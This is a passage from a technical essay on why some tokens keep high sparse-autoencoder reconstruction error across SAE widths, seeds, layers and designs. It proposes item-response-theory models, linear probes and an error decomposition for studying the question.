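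The best evidence comes from comparing SAEs of different widths. Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on a random 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000. The study covered 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, trained on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The width comparison used seven of them, all at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60, and with widths doubling from 16K to 1M.

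For each of the 21 pairs, Engels and colleagues predicted the wider SAE's squared error on a token by multiplying the narrower SAE's squared error by a single number $c$, the same for every token:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \sum_j \big( c\,\|e_{1j}\|^2 - \|e_{2j}\|^2 \big)^2$$

Here $e_{1j}$ and $e_{2j}$ are the errors of the narrower and the wider SAE on token $j$. Engels and colleagues scored the prediction by $R^2$, the share of the variance in the wider SAE's errors that it explains. $R^2$ fell as the gap between the two widths grew but remained high overall, so they concluded that wider SAEs mostly fail on the same contexts as narrower ones.

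A perfect fit is exactly what the additive model for log error implies when every token has the same discrimination. Without noise, that model gives $\log E_{1j} = b_j - \theta_1$ and $\log E_{2j} = b_j - \theta_2$. Subtracting the first from the second removes the token's difficulty:

$$E_{2j} = e^{-(\theta_2-\theta_1)}\,E_{1j}$$

The wider SAE's error is then the same multiple of the narrower one's on every token, so $c^* = e^{-(\theta_2-\theta_1)}$ and $R^2 = 1$. This holds for squared error as well as relative error, because relative error divides both SAEs' squared errors on a token by the same squared length. If tokens differ in discrimination, the multiple becomes $e^{-a_j(\theta_2-\theta_1)}$, and no single multiple fits every token. The misfit grows with the gap in ability, which could explain why $R^2$ fell for widths further apart.

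However, Engels and colleagues say that their regressions include constant terms, which they leave out of the equations. If this regression included one, a perfect fit would also be possible when all tokens share the same floor on squared error, because the constant would absorb that floor.

### An error that hardly changes is easy to predict

The high $R^2$ is less impressive than it first appears, because these SAEs leave similar amounts of error. For the same layer and sparsity, Engels and colleagues fitted the average error as a function of width $n$:

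$$\text{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives an error of 0.31 at a width of 16K and 0.22 at 1M. Making the SAE 64 times as wide removes only 29 percent of the error, and a single doubling removes between 4 and 8 percent. Engels and colleagues explain that most of the error at 16K comes from components that barely change with width, so a slightly smaller copy of a token's current error predicts its error in a wider SAE well.

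$R^2$ can be high even when discrimination varies a lot between tokens. Suppose log errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens, and discrimination has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The error on about one token in 40 would then rise as SAEs got wider. Yet if the average improvement matched the formula's prediction and there were no other noise, $R^2$ would still be about 0.88 between the narrowest and widest SAEs, and 0.99 between the two narrowest.

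The same problem arises if tokens have error floors. Suppose each token's error is a floor plus a removable part, and both parts vary across tokens by the same proportion of their averages. Suppose also that a token's removable error in the narrowest SAE is unrelated to its removable error in the widest. The two SAEs' errors would then be related only through the floors, but $R^2$ would still be about 0.67.

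A token with a large error at width 16K usually still has one at 1M, so hard tokens do persist in the simplest sense. But this could be due to high difficulty, low discrimination or a low ceiling, and the finding doesn't show which. Errors also improved little over this range of widths.

Comparing improvements would be more informative than comparing errors. With four SAEs in order of width, one can correlate $\log E_{1j} - \log E_{2j}$ with $\log E_{3j} - \log E_{4j}$ across tokens. The correlation should be near zero if all tokens have the same discrimination, and positive if some tokens consistently improve more slowly than others. The two differences should not share an SAE, because that SAE's chance errors would enter them with opposite signs and push the correlation down. The seven Gemma Scope SAEs are enough for this test, so it would require no new training.

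There is already a hint that the correlation would be positive. Engels and colleagues added a second predictor to their regression, the size of the part of the narrower SAE's error that no linear map of the activation can predict. This reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5 percent. Two tokens with the same total error at one width can therefore differ, slightly but predictably, in how much a wider SAE helps.

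Uneven improvement would also fit with feature splitting, since only some of a wider SAE's extra directions represent new concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) broke the directions of large SAEs into simpler ones. For example, a direction for Einstein split into directions for scientists, Germany and prominent figures, among others. A token could improve greatly when a wider SAE adds a missing direction for its main concept, but it has less room to improve if a narrower SAE already describes it well with three general directions and the wider one adds a specific one.

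### Long activations and shared training data

A token can be hard or easy for several SAEs at once for reasons that have little to do with its content. One is the length of its activation vector, which Engels and colleagues did not correct for when they compared squared errors. Length is probably not the whole explanation. They dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, which removed the massive activations at the start, and in a separate test activation length predicted an SAE's error much less well than the full activation did. But least squares gives the most weight to tokens with the largest squared errors, so a minority of long activations could still account for much of the $R^2$. Repeating the regression using only the error outside the dominant direction would show whether they do.

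Shared training data is harder to rule out. Google DeepMind trained most of the seven SAEs together on the same data. *Tokenized SAEs* attributes the lower error on common word sequences to memorisation, because those sequences dominate training. The SAEs also use fewer directions on them. All SAEs trained on the same text would therefore tend to have high error on the same rare sequences. A different training set could change the difficulty ranking of the tokens even if the language model and its activations stayed the same.

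To test this, a researcher could choose rare phrases that several SAEs reconstruct badly and train a new SAE on data where those phrases are common, without changing the language model. If the new SAE reconstructs them as well as ordinary phrases, their difficulty came from the SAE's training data. *Domain-specific SAEs* similarly compares SAEs trained on one subject with a general SAE, but it averages over all the text in a subject.

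*Breaking the Block* (2025) provides another example, from chat models. It measured SAE error on special tokens, the markers that structure a conversation, and compared a training method that keeps each example intact with methods that divide the training text into blocks. Among standard SAEs, keeping examples intact gave the lowest error on these tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs generally did better than standard ones. The difficulty of special tokens therefore depends on the SAE as well as the language model. This does not show that the ranking of tokens by difficulty changed, however, because error on ordinary tokens may have fallen by the same proportion.

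### Different seeds

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed start from different directions and can learn very different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine SAEs that differed in this way. On Llama-3-8B, only about 30 percent of features were shared between runs. Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to some direction in the other SAE is at least 0.7. By that standard, the SAEs they trained on ten models shared between 44 and 68 percent of their features.

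Total error, in contrast, hardly depends on the seed. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) reports results for four SAE layouts with three seeds each. After 10 million tokens, the best layout explained 0.518, 0.518 and 0.519 of the variance, and no layout's seeds differed by more than 0.005. Total error also settles earlier in training than the learned directions do. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by the twentieth pass through the data, while the learned directions kept growing more alike across seeds for over a thousand passes.

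Equal totals don't imply equal errors on individual tokens. Suppose each seed gave every token an independent random error, with a standard deviation of half the mean. Over 97,000 tokens, the averages of two seeds would typically differ by about 0.2 percent. The averages could therefore match to the third decimal place even if the tokens that were hard under one seed were unrelated to those that were hard under another.

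Something in between is more likely. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. The other features differ individually but largely span the same subspaces, so their combinations can produce largely the same vectors. Delisle and Tan describe an extreme case in which each SAE built the dominant direction from a different set of features, but all of them reconstructed it almost perfectly.

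Two SAEs that share a subspace can still have different errors on the same token if each may use only a few directions per token. For example, two SAEs might reconstruct activations in a plane using one direction at a time. The first has directions every 60° starting at 0°, and the second has them every 60° starting at 30°. The first SAE reconstructs an activation at 0° perfectly, while the second loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. For an activation at 30°, the errors are swapped. The two SAEs have the same average error over the circle, but different activations are hard for each.

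Paulo and Belrose found that the features all nine SAEs shared tended to be the most frequently active, while the least active features tended to appear in only one SAE, although many unshared features were also very active. Results on tokens that depend on rare concepts may therefore vary most from seed to seed. These tokens are also natural candidates for a list of hard tokens, so without several seeds, a researcher could easily mistake bad luck in one training run for difficulty.

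Measuring whether the same tokens stay hard requires only comparing the per-token errors of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs trained with different seeds. No published study seems to have reported this comparison.

### Sparsity and SAE design

Engels and colleagues held L0 near 60 when they compared widths, so they didn't test what happens when SAEs may use more directions. A change in sparsity can reverse which of two tokens is harder. Suppose that token A contains 100 perpendicular features of equal strength, all of which the SAE has learned, and that token B contains 20, of which the SAE has learned 14. With 50 active directions, the SAE misses half of A's features and 30 percent of B's, so A is harder. With 80, A's error falls to 20 percent but B's stays at 30 percent, so B is harder. A single measure of difficulty can't describe both tokens, because reducing A's error takes more active directions,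 while reducing B's takes an SAE that has learned more of its features.

SAE designs differ in how they allocate directions across tokens. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* points out that using a fixed number of directions per token, as TopK does, wastes some on the start-of-text marker, whose activation is always identical. Its designs use those directions for difficult tokens instead, so a token like A should be much easier for them than for a TopK SAE.

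Flexibility can also favour the wrong tokens. Naihin and Stambler explain that under BatchTopK, long activations take a larger share of the batch's budget whatever their content. This could make shorter activations in the same batch seem harder than they are. A design change can also have a large effect on a few tokens and none on the rest. In Naihin and Stambler's comparison, changing the encoder mattered only for the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. A correlation over all tokens could miss such a change.

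### Layers, contexts and models

Moving to another layer changes both the SAE and the activation, so in item response theory terms, the respondent and the item are new. If the same tokens were still hard, their difficulty would have to come from something that persists from layer to layer.

The main evidence comes from Wes Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small, which used one SAE per layer. Gurnee looked for predictors of excess damage, the damage a reconstruction did beyond that of a random error of the same size. Excess damage correlated most strongly with excess damage on the same token at other layers. It also correlated with the token's position and with the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, and slightly with the number of active directions.

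Consistent difficulty is one explanation for these correlations, but at least two others are possible. First, each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so activations at neighbouring layers are often similar and should produce similar failures. Correlations between distant layers would therefore be stronger evidence of consistent difficulty. Second, the model's prediction may be more sensitive to errors at some tokens than at others. Suppose an SAE's errors always produce three times the KL divergence of random errors. The divergences might be 0.3 and 0.1 at a sensitive token, an excess of 0.2, but 0.03 and 0.01 at a less sensitive one, an excess of 0.02. If each token's sensitivity is similar at every layer, the excesses will be correlated across layers even though the SAEs do equally well on both tokens. Comparing ratios instead of differences would remove this effect.

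Gurnee also averaged the excess damage over every occurrence of each token. The 20 worst tokens at layer 6 had no obvious pattern, and the damage varied widely between occurrences of the same token. Gurnee took this to mean that the failures depend on context. The list included tokens that occurred as few as five times, and with so much variation some of them may have reached the top by chance. A better summary would be the share of total variance that lies between different tokens rather than between occurrences of the same token. If that share is small, a list of hard tokens is of little use, and the unit of study has to be the token in its context.

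Comparing language models is harder because they often divide text into tokens differently. Gemma 2 2B and 9B share a vocabulary, so running both on the same passages gives matched scores for every token. The closest existing evidence is the difference Delisle and Tan found between massive tokens in GPT-2 and in Qwen-2.5-7B, but that difference may come mostly from how the SAEs were trained.

### Mapping tokens that are hard for only some SAEs

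If difficulty changes with the kind of SAE, averaging over all the SAEs discards useful information. A token that only TopK SAEs fail on needs a different fix from one that every SAE fails on. A two-parameter model with all discriminations positive cannot describe two SAEs that are each better on different groups of tokens, because it gives the SAE with higher ability a better expected score on every token.

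The latent space item response model can. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied it to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning tasks. It adds one term to the Rasch model:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y_{ij}=1) = \theta_i - b_j - \|z_i - w_j\|$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The new term is the distance between two points on a map, one for the respondent ($z_i$) and one for the item ($w_j$). Fitting the model estimates these positions along with the abilities and difficulties. A short distance means that the respondent does better on the item than its ability and the item's difficulty alone would predict. Only the distances matter, so the map's axes have no meaning and rotating the map does not change the fit.

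For reconstruction errors, the corresponding model is

$$\log E_{ij} = b_j - \theta_i + \|z_i - w_j\| + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

If two SAEs have the same ability and lie at distances of 0.2 and 1.3 from a token, the more distant one should have about three times ($e^{1.1}$) the error of the other. A token that is hard only for TopK SAEs would lie far from them and close to SAEs of other designs, while a token that is hard for all SAEs would have a high $b_j$ regardless of its position. The R package *lsirm12pl* can already fit this kind of model, though nobody appears to have used it on SAEs.

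Luo and colleagues' results show that separate clusters in such a map don't necessarily reflect different skills. Questions from one BBH task, Navigation, formed two clusters, one containing the 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and the other the 105 whose answer was "Yes". In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, the scoring method produced part of the clustering. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the evaluation compared the probabilities of option labels, such as A and B, than when it compared the full text of the options.

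Activation length could do the same on a map of tokens. To check, one could borrow Luo and colleagues' measure of clustering, which looks at the ten nearest neighbours of each item:

$$A = \frac{O - N}{1 - N}$$

$O$ is the average share of an item's neighbours that are in its group, and $N$ is the same average after shuffling the group labels. If on average 40 percent of a token's neighbours belong to its length group, compared with 25 percent after shuffling, then $A$ is 0.2. A value near zero would mean that length does not explain the clusters. The same check works for a token's position and source document.

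When a group does explain the clusters, researchers can add a term for how well each respondent does on that group and refit the map. When Luo and colleagues did this for the correct answers, the clusters weakened, but differences between models remained. Two models whose totals differed by only 14 correct answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions when the new term was left out of their scores.

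The main obstacle to mapping tokens is again the small number of SAEs. Luo and colleagues had 1,348 results for each question. The 20-SAE design proposed earlier gives 16 scores per token after averaging copies with different seeds, and a two-dimensional map requires estimating a difficulty and two coordinates for each token from those scores. The positions of individual tokens would be unreliable, although large clusters might still be visible.

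When the researcher already knows which SAEs belong together, a direct comparison is simpler. The researcher subtracts each SAE's ability from the scores and compares a token's average log error under the two methods. With 12 SAEs of one kind, 4 of the other and independent residuals with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is $0.3\sqrt{1/12+1/4}$, or about 0.17. The method would have to change a token's error by about 40 percent for the difference to reach two standard errors, and about 9,000 of 200,000 tokens would pass that threshold by chance. The map is more useful when a study includes many SAEs from different sources and nobody knows in advance which ones fail in the same way.

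## What predicts that a token will be hard

The best predictor of an SAE's error that researchers have tested is the activation vector itself. Engels and colleagues trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, to predict the squared length of the error on each token. The weights $a$ minimise

$$\sum_j \big(a^\top x_j - \|e_j\|^2\big)^2$$

On held-out tokens from the data set used to compare SAE widths, the probes explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in squared error. This range seems to exclude the first and last few layers, because for SAEs with an L0 near 50, $R^2$ was low in the first few layers, rose quickly to between 0.8 and 0.95, and fell steeply in the last few. Wider and sparser SAEs had less predictable errors.

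The probes might do somewhat worse on new documents. Engels and colleagues split the tokens at random, so the training set included an average of about 500 tokens from each passage. A probe has thousands of weights, so it could learn which passages have high errors.

### Why a linear probe can predict a squared length

Squared length is not a linear function. If an activation doubles, its squared length quadruples but the probe's output only doubles. Engels and colleagues explain the probes' success with the idea that activations are sums of sparse features. Suppose that an SAE's error consists of features that it has not learned, $e = \sum_i w_i y_i$, where the directions $y_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to everything the SAE has learned. The strength $w_i$ is zero when feature $i$ is absent. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared length is

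$$\|e\|^2 = \sum_i w_i^2$$

Now suppose that each feature always has the same strength $s_i$ when it is present. Then $w_i^2 = s_i w_i$ whether the feature is present or absent, and the weights $a = \sum_i s_i y_i$ give

$$a^\top x = \sum_i s_i w_i = \sum_i w_i^2 = \|e\|^2$$

The probe predicts the squared error exactly. For example, if the SAE lacks two features with strengths 3 and 2, the squared error is 9 when only the first is present, 4 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. The probe $3y_1 + 2y_2$ gives the same three values, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the features' strengths when present and 0 otherwise.

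Real features vary in strength, which makes the prediction imperfect. For strengths that follow independent Poisson distributions with a mean of 1, Engels and colleagues print a correlation of 0.73, but their own formula gives $6/\sqrt{44}$, or 0.90, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.82. If features are rare and independent and all have the same distribution of strengths, then

$$R^2 \approx \frac{m_3^2}{m_2\,m_4}$$

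where $m_k$ is the average of the $k$-th power of a feature's strength when it is present. This gives 0.94 for strengths spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 0.75 for an exponential distribution, in which weak activations are the most common. Both values are within the measured range, so unlearned features could account for the probes' success without any other cause.

Directions in a real model overlap, which adds a term $2 w_i w_j\, y_i^\top y_j$ for every pair of features present together. These terms are small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are present at once. To check the argument, Engels and colleagues used an SAE's own reconstructions, whose composition they knew, and trained a probe to predict each reconstruction's squared length. The inner product of the probe's weights with each of the SAE's learned directions was close to that direction's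 average activation, roughly as expected. The argument may also explain why wider SAEs have less predictable errors: they have fewer features left to learn, so more of their error comes from other sources.

### Four simpler predictors

Engels and colleagues also predicted the error from one property at a time, using Gemma 2 9B SAEs with 131,000 directions. The properties were the token's identity, the norm (length) of its activation, the number of directions the SAE used on it, and the language model's loss. Token identity beat a linear probe on the full activation in the first few layers. Otherwise, all four properties did much worse than the probe, especially in later layers. Early layers process each token mostly on its own, so their activations contain little information besides the token's identity. A predictor based on identity can learn a separate average for each token, which makes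 it more flexible than a linear function of the activation.

Hard tokens may still be the ones with many features, despite the weak result for the number of active directions. An SAE has no direction to activate for a feature it hasn't learned, so the count can be low on the tokens where the SAE misses the most features.

### Does frequency matter?

Two studies of GPT-2 small disagree about whether rare tokens are harder. They apparently used the same set of SAEs, which Joseph Bloom trained, but differed in most other ways.

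| | *Tokenized SAEs* | Gurnee |
|---|---|---|
| Text | One or two tokens after the start-of-text marker | Passages of 128 tokens |
| Layers | 5, 8 and 11 | All layers, with a list of the worst tokens at layer 6 |
| Outcome | Squared error | Damage to predictions beyond that of a random error of equal size |
| Finding | Lower error on common tokens | No correlation with frequency |

The choice of layer is the least likely explanation, because layer 6 lies between two layers where *Tokenized SAEs* found the effect.

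The difference in text matters more. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the SAE receives exactly the same vector whenever a training sequence begins with "the", which may happen many times in a large training set. *Tokenized SAEs* measured the error on these repeated vectors, where memorisation should be strongest. In Gurnee's passages, fewer than one token in a hundred came directly after the start-of-text marker, and the activations of the rest depended on a longer context that rarely recurs. Common pairs of tokens also had lower error, but the effect was weaker than for single tokens, which suggests that even one more token of context reduces it. Some of the weakening could also be because common pairs vary less in frequency than single tokens do.

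The choice of outcome could also hide an effect. If the SAE's squared error were twice as large on rare tokens, but the model's next prediction were half as sensitive to errors there, the damage would be the same for rare and common tokens. Gurnee subtracted the damage that a random error causes, which also removes part of the effect of a larger error, but not all of it, since the excess damage was still correlated with cosine similarity.

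The difference in text therefore seems the better explanation, but no one has tested it directly. A researcher could measure both squared error and the damage on the same running text, then measure squared error again with the same tokens placed directly after the marker. If frequency predicts squared error only directly after the marker, the difference in text explains the disagreement. If frequency predicts squared error in both settings but doesn't predict the damage, the difference in outcome explains it.

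The relationship may not be a straight line either. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined which tokens have their own learned direction at layer 0 of GPT-2 small. About 67 percent of these directions belonged to tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, and only 6 percent to the thousand most common tokens. The paper concludes that dedicated directions favour tokens of middling frequency. However, the top thousand tokens make up only 2 percent of GPT-2's roughly 50,000-token vocabulary. Per token, they have almost as many dedicated directions as the middle group, and both groups have roughly ten times as many as the rarest 40,000 tokens. This suggests that the benefit of frequency levels off among common tokens, although the paper did not measure whether a dedicated direction lowers the error.

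Token frequency may also be a misleading guide to difficulty, because the frequency that matters for an SAE is how often each feature occurs. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. A rare surname may consist mostly of common features, such as being a name and starting with a capital letter, while a common word like "it" can carry rare features from earlier in the passage.

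### Position in the context

Later tokens are usually harder, but the pattern depends on where in the model the SAE is applied. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error of residual-stream SAEs rose with token position and gradually levelled off. The error of attention-output SAEs was nearly flat after 100 tokens, and that of MLP-output SAEs peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Gao and colleagues also found later tokens harder, and suggest that the residual stream contains more features at later positions because more context has accumulated.

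The first token is among the easiest items in a response matrix by relative error, but it can be among the hardest by splice loss. Gao and colleagues found that it had an exceptionally low normalised error, largely because its activation was usually more than ten times as long as the others. But at the layers where this happened, replacing first-token activations with reconstructions damaged the model's predictions significantly more than replacing later ones. They suggest that the model uses the first token's long activation when predicting later tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded special tokens such as the start-of-text marker from their analysis, and found signs that replacing the first few ordinary tokens did slightly less damage than replacing later ones, though the measurements were noisy.

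### Explaining difficulty while estimating it

These predictors overlap. For example, first tokens have activations with large norms, and computer code has its own common tokens. Correlating each property with the error separately therefore can't show which one matters. Explanatory item response models estimate the tokens' difficulties and the effects of all the properties together. Estimating the difficulties first and then regressing them on the properties would treat noisy estimates as exact.

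The original version is the linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973. It makes an item's difficulty a weighted sum of its properties:

$$b_j = \sum_q \beta_q X_{jq}$$

Here $X_{jq}$ is the value of property $q$ for item $j$, and the weights $\beta_q$ are the same for all items. The model therefore assigns the same difficulty to any two items with the same properties. De Boeck (2008), in *Random Item IRT Models*, calls this unrealistic and adds a residual $\delta_j$ for the difficulty that the properties do not explain.

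De Boeck fitted both versions to a questionnaire that asked 316 students whether they would curse, scold or shout in various frustrating situations. An item was "difficult" if few students agreed with it. The variance was 1.28 for the item difficulties and 0.16 for the residual, so the properties explained 87.5 percent of the variance in difficulty. Adding the residual barely changed the estimated effects but more than doubled their standard errors. Without it, the model treats every answer as separate evidence about the properties, even though the study has only 24 items.

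Including a residual can change a study's conclusions. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*, Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) gave number puzzles to 570 people and predicted each puzzle's difficulty from five mental operations. All five operations had significant effects without the residual, but only four did with it. The operations explained 69 percent of the variation in difficulty.

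The residual matters just as much with SAEs. Suppose twelve SAEs score each token, the unexplained difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.3. A regression that treats all the scores as independent would report standard errors about a third of their correct size.

According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), researchers have not applied most explanatory item response models to AI. A version for tokens could keep the additive model for log error and split each token's difficulty into parts:

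$$b_j = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\|x_j\| + \beta_2 \log_2 f_j + \beta_3 \log_2 p_j + \beta_4 m_j + \gamma_{d(j)} + \delta_j$$

Here $f_j$ is how often the token occurs in the SAEs' training data, $p_j$ is its position in the context, and $m_j$ is the number of features needed to describe it. The term $\gamma_{d(j)}$ is the effect of the token's domain, such as code or news, and $\delta_j$ is the part of the token's difficulty that the other terms don't explain. If $\beta_2$ were −0.05, a token about 1,000 times rarer than another would have a log error 0.5 higher, or about 65 percent more error, all else equal.

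The coefficient for the activation norm depends on the score. If an SAE's error grows in proportion to the activation, $\beta_1$ is 2 for squared error and 0 for relative error. The effect also may not be linear in the logarithm of the norm. The standard SAE that Naihin and Stambler trained failed only on the quarter of tokens with the largest activation norms, so it is safer to estimate a separate effect for each quarter. Their cosine SAE did not fail there, so the effect can also differ between SAEs. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019) describes how to let the effect of an item property vary across respondents.

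The number of features needed is the hardest term to measure, because nobody knows a token's true features. The number of directions used by an SAE that is not one of the respondents is a better measure than the number an SAE needs to bring the error below some threshold, provided that the first SAE's design lets its number vary from token to token. The threshold count is almost a measure of difficulty already, so it would explain most of the variation without revealing why some tokens are hard.

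These properties can also predict how quickly a token's error falls as SAEs get wider, which matters more for persistent difficulty. In the earlier model based on each SAE's known width and L0, the slope for width becomes

$$a_j = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \log_2 f_j + \alpha_2 \log_2 p_j + \zeta_j$$

where $\zeta_j$ is the part of the slope that frequency and position do not explain. If rare tokens are hard because narrow SAEs have no directions for them, wider SAEs should help them most, and $\alpha_1$ should be negative. There is some support for this in *Tokenized SAEs*, which found that directions responded to fewer different tokens as SAEs grew. Rare tokens would then be hard at first but not persistently hard. If late tokens are hard because they contain more features, allowing more active directions should help them more than extra width would. The model's slope for L0 can test this.

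Using the known width instead of an estimated ability also makes the model easier to fit. *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* shows how to fit explanatory models, including ones with a residual, in standard regression software. That software can't fit the two-parameter model, which multiplies an unknown discrimination by an unknown ability. When the width is known, the slopes become ordinary regression coefficients that vary between tokens. Researchers who prefer to estimate ability can use Bürkner's package, which handles both the product of two unknowns and continuous scores.

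### Predicting a failure without naming its cause

An explanatory model with five properties would probably predict errors less accurately than Engels and colleagues' probe. But the probe's accuracy reveals little about why a token is hard, because the activation encodes most of the candidate causes. Delisle and Tan ran regressions on GPT-2 activations to predict how common the current token was in the training data. The full activation scored 0.938, where 1 is perfect, while the norm alone scored 0.000. The full activation scored 0.988 when predicting the logarithm of the token's position. A probe could therefore predict errors from frequency, position, unlearned features or any mixture of them, and its $R^2$ would not show which.

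The probe is also of little practical use for forecasting, because training it requires the SAE's errors, and anyone who has the SAE can compute the error on a new token directly. It is useful as evidence that the errors have a regular structure.

Predicting an item's difficulty from its content is more useful when there are few respondents. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) trains a model to predict a question's difficulty from its text while fitting the item response model, so it can estimate the difficulty of a new question without any responses to it. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) also learns a numerical description of each item's content in the same procedure. According to the paper, traditional methods often need hundreds of responses per item, far more than the dozen or so that a set of SAEs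 provides. A study of SAEs could improve its noisy slope estimates in a similar way, by pulling each one towards the value predicted for similar tokens instead of towards the average for all tokens.

The probe could still help find causes. After fitting the explanatory model, a researcher could test whether the activation predicts the residual difficulty $\delta_j$. If it does, the list of properties is missing something systematic, which the researcher could try to identify by comparing the probe's weights with the learned directions of a much wider SAE. By the argument for perpendicular features, the probe's weights should align most strongly with features that the narrower SAE lacks and that are strong when they occur. The wider SAE's directions often have readable descriptions, which would suggest names for the missing features.

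A named property can have a large coefficient without being a cause of the error. Changing one thing and measuring the error again gives stronger evidence, and Naihin and Stambler did this for the activation norm. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. Changing only the encoder, which produced a cosine SAE, reduced this to 0.55 times. They also found a likely mechanism. Most of the standard SAE's directions had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86 percent of these unmatched directions' activations fell on the same quarter of tokens. Long activations are therefore hard for standard SAEs largely because of the encoder, which a regression on the standard SAE's errors alone could not have established.

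## What the persistent error is made of and what reduces it

Some tokens keep a large error at every SAE width researchers have tested, and how to reduce it depends on the cause. The SAE may have no direction for something in the activation. The activation may contain something that no short list of directions can describe. Or the SAE may have suitable directions but use them badly. Engels and colleagues included these three possible causes in a model of the error and tried to measure how much each contributes.

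### A model with three parts

The model treats an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i y_i + D(x)$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its strength, which is zero on most tokens. The remainder $D(x)$ could be random noise or any structure that needs many directions at once. Suppose that an SAE of width $n$ has learned the $n$ most common features, but only approximately, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and strengths $\hat{w}_i$. Its error is then

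$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i>n} w_i y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i\le n} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced}}$$

Suppose a token's activation is the sum of a learned feature of strength 5 that the SAE estimates as 4, an unlearned feature of strength 3, and a dense remainder of length 2, all perpendicular to each other. The squared error is $1 + 9 + 4 = 14$. A wider SAE that learned the missing feature perfectly would reduce the error to 5, but widening it further would not help.

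### Linear and nonlinear error

Nobody can observe the three parts directly, so Engels and colleagues estimated them with a linear map. For each SAE, they fitted the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error vector from the activation:

$$B^* = \arg\min_B \sum_j \|B x_j - e_j\|^2$$

The prediction $B^*x$ is the linear error, and the rest, $e - B^*x$, is the nonlinear error. If the unlearned features and the dense remainder lie in dimensions perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned, $B$ can copy those dimensions. The linear error then contains the first two parts of the model, and the nonlinear error contains the third, which Engels and colleagues assume no linear map can predict.

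The linear maps explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, and less for SAEs that were wider or used more directions. They did more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the original activations. A map that corrected only for this would predict errors pointing almost exactly along the activation, but the actual cosine similarity with the activation was about 0.5.

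At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the activations' variance as SAEs of the same sparsity got wider. All of the improvement was therefore in the linear part. For the narrowest SAE at layer 20, with 16K directions, the two parts were about equal. Combining this with the scaling formula for that layer, and assuming that the nonlinear and dense parts do not change with width, gives a rough breakdown of the FVU:

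| Part of the error | Width 16K | Width 1M |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned features (linear) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Dense remainder (linear) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.31 | 0.22 |

At four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although those layers have too few SAEs to establish the trend firmly.

The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. Engels and colleagues plotted the lengths of the linear and nonlinear parts at each SAE width for 100 tokens from the Pile. The linear part shrank as the SAEs grew, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same. This is the most direct evidence that particular tokens have an error floor, but it covers only 100 tokens at one layer.

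### Do the two parts differ in kind?

If the nonlinear error contains few unlearned features, a second SAE should reconstruct it less well than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on each part of the 16K SAE's error, using about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear part reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear part about 0.59. A language model wrote explanations of 1,000 directions from each SAE and used them to predict where the directions would be active. Its predictions scored about five percentage points higher for the linear part. The length of the nonlinear error was also harder to predict from the activations than the length of the linear error.

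These differences are in the expected direction, but the first two are small. The second SAE still explained 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear error, with directions that were almost as interpretable. That is a lot of structure if the nonlinear error consists mostly of the first SAE's mistakes.

Both parts of the error affect the language model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added one part back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model, the predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the size of that part, perhaps slightly more for the linear error.

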